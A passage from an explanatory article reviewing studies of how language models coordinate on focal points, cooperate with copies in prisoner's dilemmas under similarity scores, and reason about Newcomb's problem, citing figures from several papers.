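
The number 1 made up only 6% of the models' answers when they were just picking. As the first positive number, it is a natural choice for anyone looking for a rule the other player would also find. E is the most common letter in English text. The earlier literature calls this kind of prominence Schelling salience. People found focal points too. Many chose November, probably because they took the survey on 24 November.

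The models' written reasoning fits these changes. Ballestero and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify it. When the models were simply asked to pick, they mostly gave no strategic reason or named the obvious answer. When rewarded for matching, they mostly discussed what the other player would think of or which option stood out as a meeting point. Mehta and colleagues couldn't separate those two kinds of reasoning in people because they had only the choices. The written reasoning is weaker evidence than the choices because it may not have produced the answer, and some of the closed models show only a summary of it.

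People still matched more often than the pooled models on two of the twelve questions, which asked for a letter and a disease. The published answer shares imply that two people chose the same letter about 54% of the time, while two answers drawn from all the models matched about 46% of the time. For diseases, the figures are about 29% and 20%. Most people chose A and cancer. The models split almost evenly between A and E, and their diseases were spread over influenza, diabetes, cancer, Covid-19 and Alzheimer's. Each of these answers is a sensible focal point, but the models matched less often because their choices were divided among several.

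### Why models struggle to differ

Reasoning harder doesn't help two players choose different answers if they reason alike. If both decide that "rose" is too obvious and look for a less common flower, they may well think of the same one. When the models had to give different answers, their written reasoning was nearly twice as long as when they had to match, and most of it correctly concerned the need for an obscure answer. Even so, a fifth of the shapes they named were pentagons, and 5% of the diseases were kuru, a rare brain disease. The most varied model, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave about 24 different answers per question in 50 runs, compared with about 30 from 50 people.

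In Parikh's data, models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the same second one. When they didn't choose ketchup as a condiment, 91% of their answers were mustard. When they didn't name Edison as an inventor, 95% named Tesla. The models also favoured the same few answers when Parikh asked for an unusual fruit in the earlier version with 44 models. Durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%, so two answers would both be durian or both be rambutan about 31% of the time.

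Using different models helps much more. In the differing condition, copies agreed 27% of the time and pairs drawn from all the models agreed 8% of the time. The same change lowered agreement by 20 percentage points in the matching condition. Pairs of models that agreed more when just picking also agreed more in both other conditions.

Ballestero and colleagues then tested several possible explanations and remedies.

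Models may give matching answers when trying to differ because they can't think of enough answers or can't choose among them at random. The researchers asked 14 of the models to list 100 valid answers (or all of them, for letters and months) and then pick one at random. Most models filled the lists easily. With this procedure, copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the prompt only rewarded them for differing. Across all pairs, agreement fell from 8% to 3%.

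So the models could do much better, but they didn't use the procedure unless told to. Even then, copies agreed 12% of the time, more often than if their picks had been truly random. When one copy picked from its list and the other tried to be different, they agreed only 4% of the time, as rarely as people did. Part of that improvement came from giving the two copies different instructions.

**Temperature.** On the ten models that allowed the full test, the lowest temperature raised agreement between copies in all three conditions and the highest lowered it, so more randomness helps models differ but makes it harder for them to match. Even at the highest temperature, models were worse than people at differing and better at matching. Many users can't change the temperature. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero from all 105 models, the request had no effect on 47 of the services, including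 those for every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5.

**Personas.** The researchers also told models to answer as 50 of the human participants, given each person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation and education. This lowered agreement between copies of the same model in every condition and brought it closer to the human level. People were still better at differing, evidently because the demographic profiles didn't supply as much variety as exists among real people. When pairs were drawn from all the models, personas didn't help them differ and made them worse at matching.

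**Knowing that the other player is a copy.** In the main experiment, the prompt described the other player only as another language model. When it instead described a person using "an identical copy of you", agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matching condition and fell by 2.0 in the differing condition, both very small improvements. The written reasoning changed more. In the differing condition, models more often discussed randomising, which is the right approach against a copy, but they rarely managed to do it. Describing the other player simply as another person also had little effect on the choices.

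These results concern games in which the players' interests coincide. In social dilemmas, where the players' interests conflict, information about a copy could matter for a different reason.

### Choosing from a short list

Models compare less well with people when the options are fixed, as they often are in real decisions. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions from two experiments in *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010), which were run in Amsterdam and Nottingham with about 50 people in each city. There were 14 questions per city, each with a short list of options. The three tasks were to pick an option, guess what a partner picked, or coordinate with a partner who was also trying to match.

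Bardsley and colleagues tested two theories of how people coordinate. In cognitive hierarchy theory, people form a belief about what others are inclined to pick and respond to it. In the theory of team reasoning, players ask which rule would work best for both of them if both followed it. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so people don't seem to have a single method.

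The scores below are agreement rates multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1. Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of three Meta models with 70 billion parameters each under the name Llama, and those of two Alibaba models with 72 billion each under the name Qwen.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
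| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People picked almost at random when they had no reason to match, and matched much more often when they had one. In Amsterdam they did much better when coordinating than when guessing, which fits team reasoning. In Nottingham the two scores were close, as cognitive hierarchy theory predicts. The models' choices were already fairly concentrated when they were just picking, and they matched only slightly more often when they had a reason to, so most of their agreement on these lists was primary monoculture.

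The researchers pooled seven models from three developers (these five and OpenAI's two GPT-oss models). The pooled models remained competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people clearly beat them at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham. A few questions account for much of that gap.

One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models were split between two options. Another question offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy as a prize. People chose money and matched about 87% of the time. The models tended to choose chocolate and matched about 54% of the time, slightly less often than when they were just picking an option. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000. Many models chose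 1979 because, as few people would notice, it is the only prime number on the list.

Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning didn't reliably improve its results and sometimes made them worse. When it reasoned longer, the model often chose the first option, and it could also rely on facts that were too obscure. When the prompt placed it in Nottingham, high effort often led it to choose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league, and to choose red, the club's colour, from a list of colours. Reasoning can help only if it leads both players to the same choice, and more steps give them more chances to reach different ones.

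### What the cultural prompt changed

Three prompts were meant to improve coordination. The cultural prompt told the model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a person from the same city, and that it should choose what people from there would like. Another told it to look for an option unlike the rest, and the third explained four abstract ways in which an option can stand out. Only the cultural prompt helped much overall. In Nottingham, Llama's coordination score rose from 2.50 to 2.66 and Qwen's from 2.14 to 2.31. In Amsterdam, Qwen's rose from 1.92 to 2.80. With this prompt, the models answered the question about times of the week with Saturday night almost every time and matched about 95% of the time.

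The prompt mentioned a city but also changed the partner from another language model to a human, so some of the improvement may come from the change of partner rather than the mention of a city.

A higher score also doesn't mean that models and people would match each other. On a question listing Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida. When prompted to look for an option unlike the rest, the models chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. The models' coordination score (2.86) was nearly the same as the human score (2.88), but a person and a model playing together would usually have chosen different options.

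Aharon and colleagues measured this problem by mixing the answers of people and GPT-oss-120B in the coordination task. With the original prompt, the mixed group scored 0.87 below people alone in Nottingham and 0.54 below in Amsterdam. With the cultural prompt, the gap shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam but was still large in Nottingham, at 0.49.

### Why the two studies rank people differently

Ballestero and colleagues found models far better than people at matching, while Aharon and colleagues found people ahead in Nottingham. The difference comes partly from who is paired with whom. The 72% in the first study is for copies of one model paired with each other, whereas the human lead in the second is over a pool of seven models. Aharon and colleagues write that people stay ahead in Nottingham even when the models come from a single family, but their figures show Llama coordinating better than people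 and Qwen doing nearly as well as people. The GPT-oss models, which those figures leave out, may be the ones that fell behind.

Pairing can't be the whole explanation, because pairs drawn from all 16 models in the first study also matched more often than people did, 52% to 31%. The questions also differed. An open question leaves people with hundreds of possible cities or athletes, so their answers scatter, while models have a few strong favourites. A list of five options greatly narrows the choice for people, but it adds a source of error for models, since a model that defaults to the first option will choose differently when the order changes. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, which matched its own copies 81% of the time on the open questions.

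The human samples also differed in how much their members had in common. Fifty people in Nottingham share a city and probably much else, while the participants in the first study came from all over the United States. Neither study varied the type of question, the pairing and the human sample separately, so their relative importance is unknown. Models match better than people when they share one strong favourite, but they can lose that advantage when they don't. The pooled models did worse than people on letters, diseases and the times of the week because, in each case, several answers seemed natural and different runs settled on different ones.

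Models can also coordinate well with people if a simple rule stands out to both. In another of Aharon and colleagues' tests, the Bargaining Table, two players see disks of different values on a board and independently assign each disk to one player or the other. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value; otherwise, both lose a fifth of it. Assigning each disk to the nearer player is an obvious rule. Pairs of people earned a combined average of about 51 points. When GPT-oss-120B was paired with choices people had made earlier, the average rose to about 61. With the smaller GPT-oss-20B, it was only about 47, and more reasoning effort again brought no improvement.

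## What models do when told that the other player is like them

Ballestero and colleagues found that telling a model its partner is a copy of it hardly changes what it chooses when both players are trying to match each other's choice. The same information could matter much more in a social dilemma, where philosophers disagree about whether it gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Kundu and colleagues use in their experiments, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

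### The argument for cooperating with a copy

The best-known argument for cooperating is from Hofstadter (1985), who first published it in a magazine column in 1983 and called the idea superrationality. For the prisoner's dilemma, the argument is as follows.

1. Both players have the same options, payoffs and information.
2. Both decide by reasoning alone, and they reason in the same way, so they will reach the same answer.
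3. The outcomes in which they choose differently therefore can't happen. Either both cooperate or both defect.
4. Each player prefers 2 points to 1, so the answer they both reach should be to cooperate.

For Hofstadter, "everyone will do what I do" expressed confidence that reasoning is universal, not a belief that one player's choice somehow affects the other's.

*Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) defines an action as superrational if it gives every player the highest payoff they can get by all doing the same thing. The superrational action is to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and to swerve in chicken. When the players' positions differ, there can be no superrational action. For example, if two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers boxing and the other ballet, neither shared evening is best for both.

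Identical reasoners sometimes do best by choosing at random. In one of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people receive the same letter, and a person wins a prize by being the only one to reply. If all reply or all stay silent, nobody wins. The best rule for everyone to follow is to reply with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins. Likewise, two copies playing the game that rewards different choices can succeed half the time if each tosses a coin.

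The claim that both players reason the same way is much easier to defend for copies of a model than for people. Copies with the same prompt can still choose differently because their outputs are sampled at random, but this doesn't weaken the case for cooperating. If both copies cooperate with probability p, each scores 1 + p points on average, which is highest when p is 1.

### The causal reply

A causal decision theorist can accept that her copy will probably choose as she does and still defect. Her choice has no effect on the copy's, and defecting earns her one more point whatever the copy does. The copy will reason the same way, so each will end up with 1 point when they could have had 2. She regrets that result but doesn't think either of them made a mistake.

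The two sides can therefore agree that only two outcomes are possible, but they disagree about whether a player may pick the better one as if she also controlled the other player's choice.

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem. A player sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and she may take both or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. A good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of her in the same situation and see what it does. The replica's decision is just as informative if nobody uses it to make a prediction. The other prisoner can therefore take the predictor's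 place, and defecting is equivalent to taking the extra $1,000.

People who take one box usually leave with a million, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand, so one-boxers can ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis sided with the two-boxers because the million is either already there or it isn't, and the player has no choice about that.

### The evidential answer

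According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), an evidential decision theorist picks the action that would be the best news if she learned she had taken it. When she plays against a copy of herself, she can expect 2 points if she learns that she cooperated and 1 if she learns that she defected, so she cooperates. By the same reasoning, she takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

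Leslie (1991) imagined an exact double of himself in the other half of the universe. If he throws a stone, his double throws one too, so he can make sure a bird dies over there by throwing a stone at one here. He called this "quasi-causing". He accepted that it isn't true causation, but thought it just as good for getting things done.

The usual objection is that an action can be good news without causing a good result. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would then be bad news, but giving it up wouldn't remove the gene. Some evidential theorists reply that a person who already feels the desire learns nothing more about her genes by lighting a cigarette.

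That reply creates a problem when the players are copies, because a model that already knew exactly how likely it was to cooperate would learn nothing about its copy from its own choice. The evidential argument works only if the player is still uncertain about what it will do. Meulemans and colleagues build their theory on this uncertainty. Their idealised agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so whatever an agent learns about itself is also evidence about agents like it.

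### How much similarity cooperation needs

An agent will rarely meet an exact copy of itself, so Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium for players who are only partly alike. Let b be the probability, in one player's eyes, that the other will change strategy in the same way if she does. In a symmetric game with two players, a strategy s that both follow is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

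u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s),

where u is a player's payoff, her own strategy comes first and the other player's comes second. If b is 0, this is Nash's condition, in which everyone else stays put. If b is 1, the players compare only outcomes in which both do the same thing, and the best of those is the equilibrium, as in Hofstadter's argument.

Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma are defecting and getting 1 point each. One of them considers cooperating. She believes that the other would join her with probability b, giving her 2 points, and would otherwise keep defecting, leaving her with 0. Cooperating would get her 2b points on average, which is more than 1 only if b is above one half.

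Now suppose both players are cooperating and getting 2 points each. A player who defects gets 1 point if the other follows her, which has probability b, and 3 if not. Her expected payoff from defecting is b + 3(1 − b), or 3 − 2b, which is more than 2 only if b is below one half. So defection is the only equilibrium when b is below one half, and cooperation is the only one when b is above it.

The threshold is one half because a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains 2. If the other player's probability of cooperating is higher by b when the first player cooperates, the first player gets back 2b points on average. In the version of the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates still gives up 1 point but the other player gains 3, so a similarity of one third is enough.

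In the three-player public goods game the threshold is again one half, but in the price war the highest price is the sole equilibrium only when similarity is above two thirds. When similarity is between 0.4 and 0.5, the price war has no similarity equilibrium.

The agreement rate is different from b. Two players who each toss a coin agree half the time, but b is 0 because neither choice depends on the other. Suppose a player knows that the other will make the same choice as she does with probability X and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 2X and defecting 3 − 2X, so she should cooperate only if X is above 75%. A score of "60% similar" therefore supports cooperation if it refers to b, but not if it refers to the agreement rate.

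Kundu and colleagues offer the equilibrium mainly as a description of how models behave. They say it doesn't settle what a rational player should do, since a causal decision theorist would defect at any level of similarity.

In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues proposed an earlier form of similarity-based cooperation that can appeal to causal theorists too. As Kundu and colleagues describe it, each player submits a policy, such as a program, that receives a number measuring how different the two submitted policies are and then chooses an action. A policy might cooperate if the number is small and defect otherwise. Switching to a greedier policy raises the number and so causes the other policy to defect, which gives a player an ordinary reason not to switch. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, the score is fixed before the players choose, so their choices can't affect it and they don't have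 this reason to cooperate.

### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% similar to theirs. They explained in the prompt that similarity referred to how the two agents reason about the same strategic problem, that each agent was trying to maximise its own points, and that both saw the same information. The models gave a probability for each action, and the researchers collected ten answers at each similarity level.

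| Model | Cooperation as the score rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% at a score of 80%, then down to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

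The six models that ended up always cooperating started doing so at similarity scores between 60% and 80%. All the models except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time when the prompt didn't mention similarity, so the score made a large difference. Ten answers are too few to estimate a rate like Claude's 70% precisely, but they are enough to show a change from never cooperating to always cooperating.

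The models' written reasoning closely follows the philosophers' dispute. At a score of 100%, GPT-5.4 mini argued that defecting was better whatever the other player did, and that both players would see this and defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes argued the same way, which may explain why its cooperation collapsed at the highest scores. Under this argument, a higher score makes it more certain that both players will defect. In other runs, at a score of 80%, Haiku calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4. Those are the expected values if the score is the chance that both players make the same choice.

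Most of the models that calculated assumed instead that a player who didn't match them would defect, and several derived the threshold of one half for themselves. Another model sorted all the reasoning into 17 types of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important throughout, and superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent, so these models seem to cooperate because they think it will increase their own payoff.

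Changing the payoffs gives a stricter test of the theory. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperation from 2 points to 5 or 10, the predicted threshold fell from 50% to 20% and 10% respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost always at scores somewhere between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no real difference, as the theory predicts. Gemini also came closer to the theory at high reasoning effort, where it switched sharply from defecting to cooperating.

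Other results are inconsistent with pure calculation. "30% different" means the same as "70% similar", but when the prompt used "different" instead of "similar", Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a similarity score was unavailable.

The models also cooperated less in the public goods game, although its threshold is still one half. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, Claude stopped contributing, and only Gemini contributed at high rates. Kundu and colleagues suggest that two other players are harder to rely on, since at 50% similarity to each, both will join only a quarter of the time. But a player who maximises her average payoff doesn't need both to join, because every extra contributor adds the same 0.5 points, so the models apparently treated the group as riskier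 than it was.

In chicken, Gemma drove straight ahead every time it was told that its similarity score with the other player was 0%, apparently because it predicted that a completely different player would swerve.

### Scores based on random noise

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the other player will choose. Kundu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with five of the models and varied what the prompt said the score was based on. The stated sources included moral dilemmas, personality questions, expert-level exam questions, a questionnaire about career interests, and each model's behaviour in the same game, which ought to be far more relevant than its career interests.

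The source made almost no difference, even though the models were told in the prompt to think hard about how important it was. Whatever the source, Claude now cooperated at high rates when the similarity was about 60% or more, and its cooperation no longer dropped at the highest levels of similarity.

For two of the sources, the score was random. The prompt explained that an outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, regardless of what the agent said, and that the score was the share of results that matched. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as this score rose. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised it as irrelevant, but at a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. A perfect match between two series of a hundred coin tosses would be astonishing, but it would suggest a link between the coins and would not be evidence about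 the players.

Neither decision theory supports cooperating because of such a score. A causal theorist ignores similarity, and an evidential theorist needs real evidence about the other player. People can make this mistake too. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to strangers who seemed to share their birthday. This matters to anyone designing a system of agents, because a false or meaningless score could lead a model to cooperate with a player that will exploit it.

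### Measured similarity and models' own estimates

Kundu and colleagues also computed real similarity scores by giving the five models 150 questions from each of four benchmarks and measuring how often each pair gave the same answer. They then showed each model another model's answers and explanations, but not its own answers, and asked it to judge how similar the two models were.

The measured and self-judged scores nearly all fell between 62% and 99%. The exception was measured agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the models' answers often differed. When the models judged their similarity from the same material, they still rated it very high.

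The models then played the prisoner's dilemma with these scores. The table gives the average payoff, where two defectors each get 1 and two cooperators each get 2.

| Source of the score | Measured agreement | Models' own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |

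On the exam questions, the models almost always defected when they saw how rarely they had actually agreed, and mostly cooperated when they saw their own estimates of how often they agreed. The models seem to judge themselves alike because of each other's explanations. Their estimates stayed high when they saw only another model's reasoning, but dropped when they saw only its answers.

High measured agreement can mislead too. Two models that answered the moral questions at random would agree 49% of the time, and some of the questions are so easy that almost any model would get them right. One asks whether a surgeon should follow procedure to save a patient or make a critical mistake. Agreement on such questions does little to predict what a model will do in a prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.4 mini also scored high for similarity but defected regardless of the score, so any model that trusted the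 score and cooperated with GPT-5.4 mini got nothing.

The models' average payoff was 1.8 when they judged similarity from each other's explanations of their answers to the personality questions. That is exactly the average they would get if GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated and the other four models always did.

This is still a lot of cooperation compared with earlier experiments. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) compares other ways of getting models to cooperate on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). Letting a third party choose for the players scored 0.70, and binding contracts scored 0.80. Telling players their measured agreement on moral or personality questions would score a little over 0.7, although the models and the mix of games differed. Contracts also change the players' payoffs, whereas a similarity score works only if the players believe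 it.

### Naming the other player

In practice, an agent is more likely to learn the other model's name than a percentage. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested the effect of a name in a 20-round public goods game. In each round, every player received 10 points and could put any number into a pool, which grew by 60% before the players split it equally. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The prompt told both players either that they were facing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they were facing their own model. It also told some players to put collective welfare first and others to put their own payoff first.

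The table shows how much more or less the models contributed per round, on average, when the prompt gave their own model's name. In the second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the other player's name every round, and no longer asked for reasoning.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, both collective | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
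| First experiment, both selfish | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Second experiment, both collective | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Second experiment, both selfish | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

In the first experiment, models with a collective instruction gave less when told that the other player was a copy of them, and models with a selfish instruction gave more. A selfish evidential decision theorist would contribute more to a copy, but no version of the similarity argument explains why a model that cares about collective welfare should contribute less. Long and Teplica suspect that the models with a collective instruction expected a player as capable as themselves to take advantage of them, but the models seldom discussed this.

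Most of the pattern disappeared in the second experiment. Of the 36 average differences across all combinations of prompts, only two were larger than one point. The constant reminders may have caused part of the original effect, since Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on them and in one game counted them up to the seventh.

In a third experiment, models played with real copies of themselves in groups of four. Claude Sonnet 4 with a collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when told the other players' name, the opposite of what it did in the first experiment. Qwen3 also gave more in some conditions, Llama 4 with a selfish instruction gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The reason for the reversal isn't clear, because group size and wording also changed. Repeated play complicates the comparison further, since a player may contribute now to encourage the others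 to contribute later, whoever they are.

A name doesn't tell a model whether the other player will choose as it does, so each model has to guess. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions, Za, Panos and Čuhel separated the other player's identity from how closely its choices were expected to match the model's own. Cooperation depended on the expected match, and the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy whose choices did. That would help explain why names alone gave such unstable results. Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed different model families in opposite directions, as we would expect if some models take a causal view of rationality and others an evidential one.

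### Copies in many kinds of game

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in a wider range of games. The models played independent copies of themselves once, without communicating, and were told in every prompt that the other players were running the same model. The copies scored 0 if they did only as well as in the worst Nash equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, 1 for the best possible joint result, and −1 for the worst.

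The two strongest models did well in two-player games. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best result in four, but scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the game where players want to match but prefer different options. Most of the other 11 models, all small open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma.

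Several of the small models scored below −0.5 when they had to choose differently, so they mostly made the same choice. They could have avoided this by randomising, since the prompt asked for a probability for each action. The researchers also ran games between teams of two or three copies, but only with the small models. Most scores in these games fell below 0 once there were three actions.

Sinishaw and colleagues interpret the good results as evidence that models can use the information that they are playing a copy. The experiment can't establish this, because it has no comparison condition where the prompt omits that information. Two copies that favour the same option will match even if neither reasons about the other. Small models may also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by default. The evidence is stronger for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, because recent large models nearly always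 defect in one-shot dilemmas when told nothing about the other player, but these two might be exceptions.

### Agents that work out the similarity for themselves

Agents can also learn from experience how alike they are. In Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, agents built on large models played simple social dilemmas and chose their actions by planning. They consistently reached stable cooperation, although classical game theory predicts that both players will defect. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents could see complete records of earlier play, either against each other or against the same computer-controlled characters, and received no score.

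Meulemans and colleagues explain this with a mechanism that follows the evidential argument. The agent uses a single model to predict both its own actions and the other player's. When it considers cooperating, the model treats that possible action as evidence about what the other player will do. If the records suggest that the two behave alike, the model predicts cooperation in return, and cooperating looks better than defecting. The agent doesn't have to hold any view about decision theory, because a predictor that treats its own planned action like any other observation will reason evidentially by default.

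The agents have seen how the other player behaves, which is a firmer basis for cooperation than a percentage in a prompt. But their cooperation also depends on the planning procedure, and the result doesn't mean that a chatbot will cooperate if someone only describes the game to it.

### What models say about Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem tests the same disagreement without a second player. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published questions about Newcomb-like problems to test whether models understand decision theory and which theory they favour. More capable models tended to favour the evidential answers. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same tendency when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Philosophers lean towards the causal answer, which is to take both boxes. About 39% chose it in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, more than chose any other answer.

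A preference for one box doesn't prove that a model is applying evidential decision theory. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average under that theory, and taking both is worth $11,000. If the closed box can contain only $1,001, one box is worth about $991 and both are worth about $1,010, so an evidential theorist should now take both. In an informal test in early 2026, seven leading chatbots all took one box in the original problem, and only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched when the prize was reduced. Grok 4 calculated that taking both was worth more but still took one. The others may have assumed a perfect predictor, in which case one box is still better by a dollar. They may also have repeated a familiar answer, since people have argued about the original problem online for decades.

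ChatGPT 5.2 was among the chatbots that took one box in Newcomb's problem, while GPT-5.4 mini defected in a prisoner's dilemma against a player that the prompt described as 100% similar to it. If Lewis was right that the two problems are the same, these choices contradict each other. They came from different OpenAI models, so neither model is necessarily inconsistent. But even if a developer's chatbot takes one box, the developer's other models may not cooperate with a copy of themselves.

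## How models from different developers differ in social dilemmas

Kundu and colleagues found that nearly all recent models defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma when the prompt doesn't mention similarity, so models from different developers differ little in that game. They differ far more in games that last several rounds, where a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

### Twenty-five models and 38 games

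*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes the widest comparison, testing 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds. The models knew the number of rounds and saw all of both players' earlier moves. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, so the words "cooperate" and "defect" couldn't influence the choice.

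In coordination games, Affonso scored each model by the share of rounds in which the two players' choices matched. Scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06. The coefficient was 0.11 for games that reward thinking several steps ahead, such as guessing two-thirds of the average guess. An index of competitiveness also fell in a narrow range, from 0.28 to 0.38.

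Affonso averaged each model's cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which it chose the cooperative action, over ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and games about a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a crowded bar. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 71.5% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, which is the 48-fold spread in the paper's headline.

That ratio is sensitive to small changes in the lower rate, which is close to zero. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3% of the time, the ratio would have been 24. But the contrast with the other games doesn't depend on that ratio. The coefficient of variation for the 25 cooperation rates is about 0.52, almost nine times the figure for coordination. Part of the contrast arises because matching takes two players, so a model's coordination score also depends on its opponents, and averaging over many opponents pulls the models'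 scores together.

If Opus and GPT-5 Nano each chose independently at their average rates, they would make the same choice in 29% of rounds. Two copies of Opus would agree in 59% and two copies of GPT-5 Nano in 97%. In actual play, two copies of Opus would probably agree in more than 59% of rounds, because each would respond to the other's cooperation.

### How much the developer explains

Affonso concludes that a model's developer explains more of the spread in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation do. The table cited for this gives averages and ranges for each developer but no comparable figures for the other three factors.

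In a rough check of the 25 published rates, developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between models. Randomly assigned developer labels would account for 25% on average, because the 25 models are split among only seven developers, three of which have a single model.

The design of the experiment explains nearly as much. Sixteen mostly small models played each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents that followed fixed rules. The other nine, all larger, played only the scripted opponents, and only once in each combination. Whether a model was among the sixteen or the nine accounts for about 36% of the variance, compared with 4% expected by chance. The four most cooperative models, all from Anthropic, were among the nine, and GPT-5 Nano was among the sixteen, so the models at the two ends of the 48-fold spread faced different sets of opponents.

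Part of the gap in cooperation between Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 came from their opponents. Opus's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku's. Haiku cooperated in 69% of rounds after its opponent cooperated and in 5% after its opponent defected. If it had responded the same way to opponents as cooperative as Opus's, its cooperation rate after the first round would have risen from about 37% to 51%, closing a little under half of the gap. This estimate may adjust too much for opponents, because they also respond to how a model treats them.

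Cooperation rates also overlap heavily between developers. OpenAI's eight models cooperated between 1.5% and 54% of the time, and Google's six between 8% and 57%. Knowing which of the two companies made a model therefore helps little in predicting how often it will cooperate.

Affonso also compared the words that models used to explain their moves, and only Anthropic's models had a recognisable shared style. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is positive if a model's wording is closer to that of its developer's other models than to that of other developers' models. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's −0.60, while the score across all developers was 0.001. The wording of models from different developers was 1.33 times as far apart as that of models from the same developer, but the ratio fell to 1.0 when Anthropic was excluded.

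### Why similar models defect in a single round

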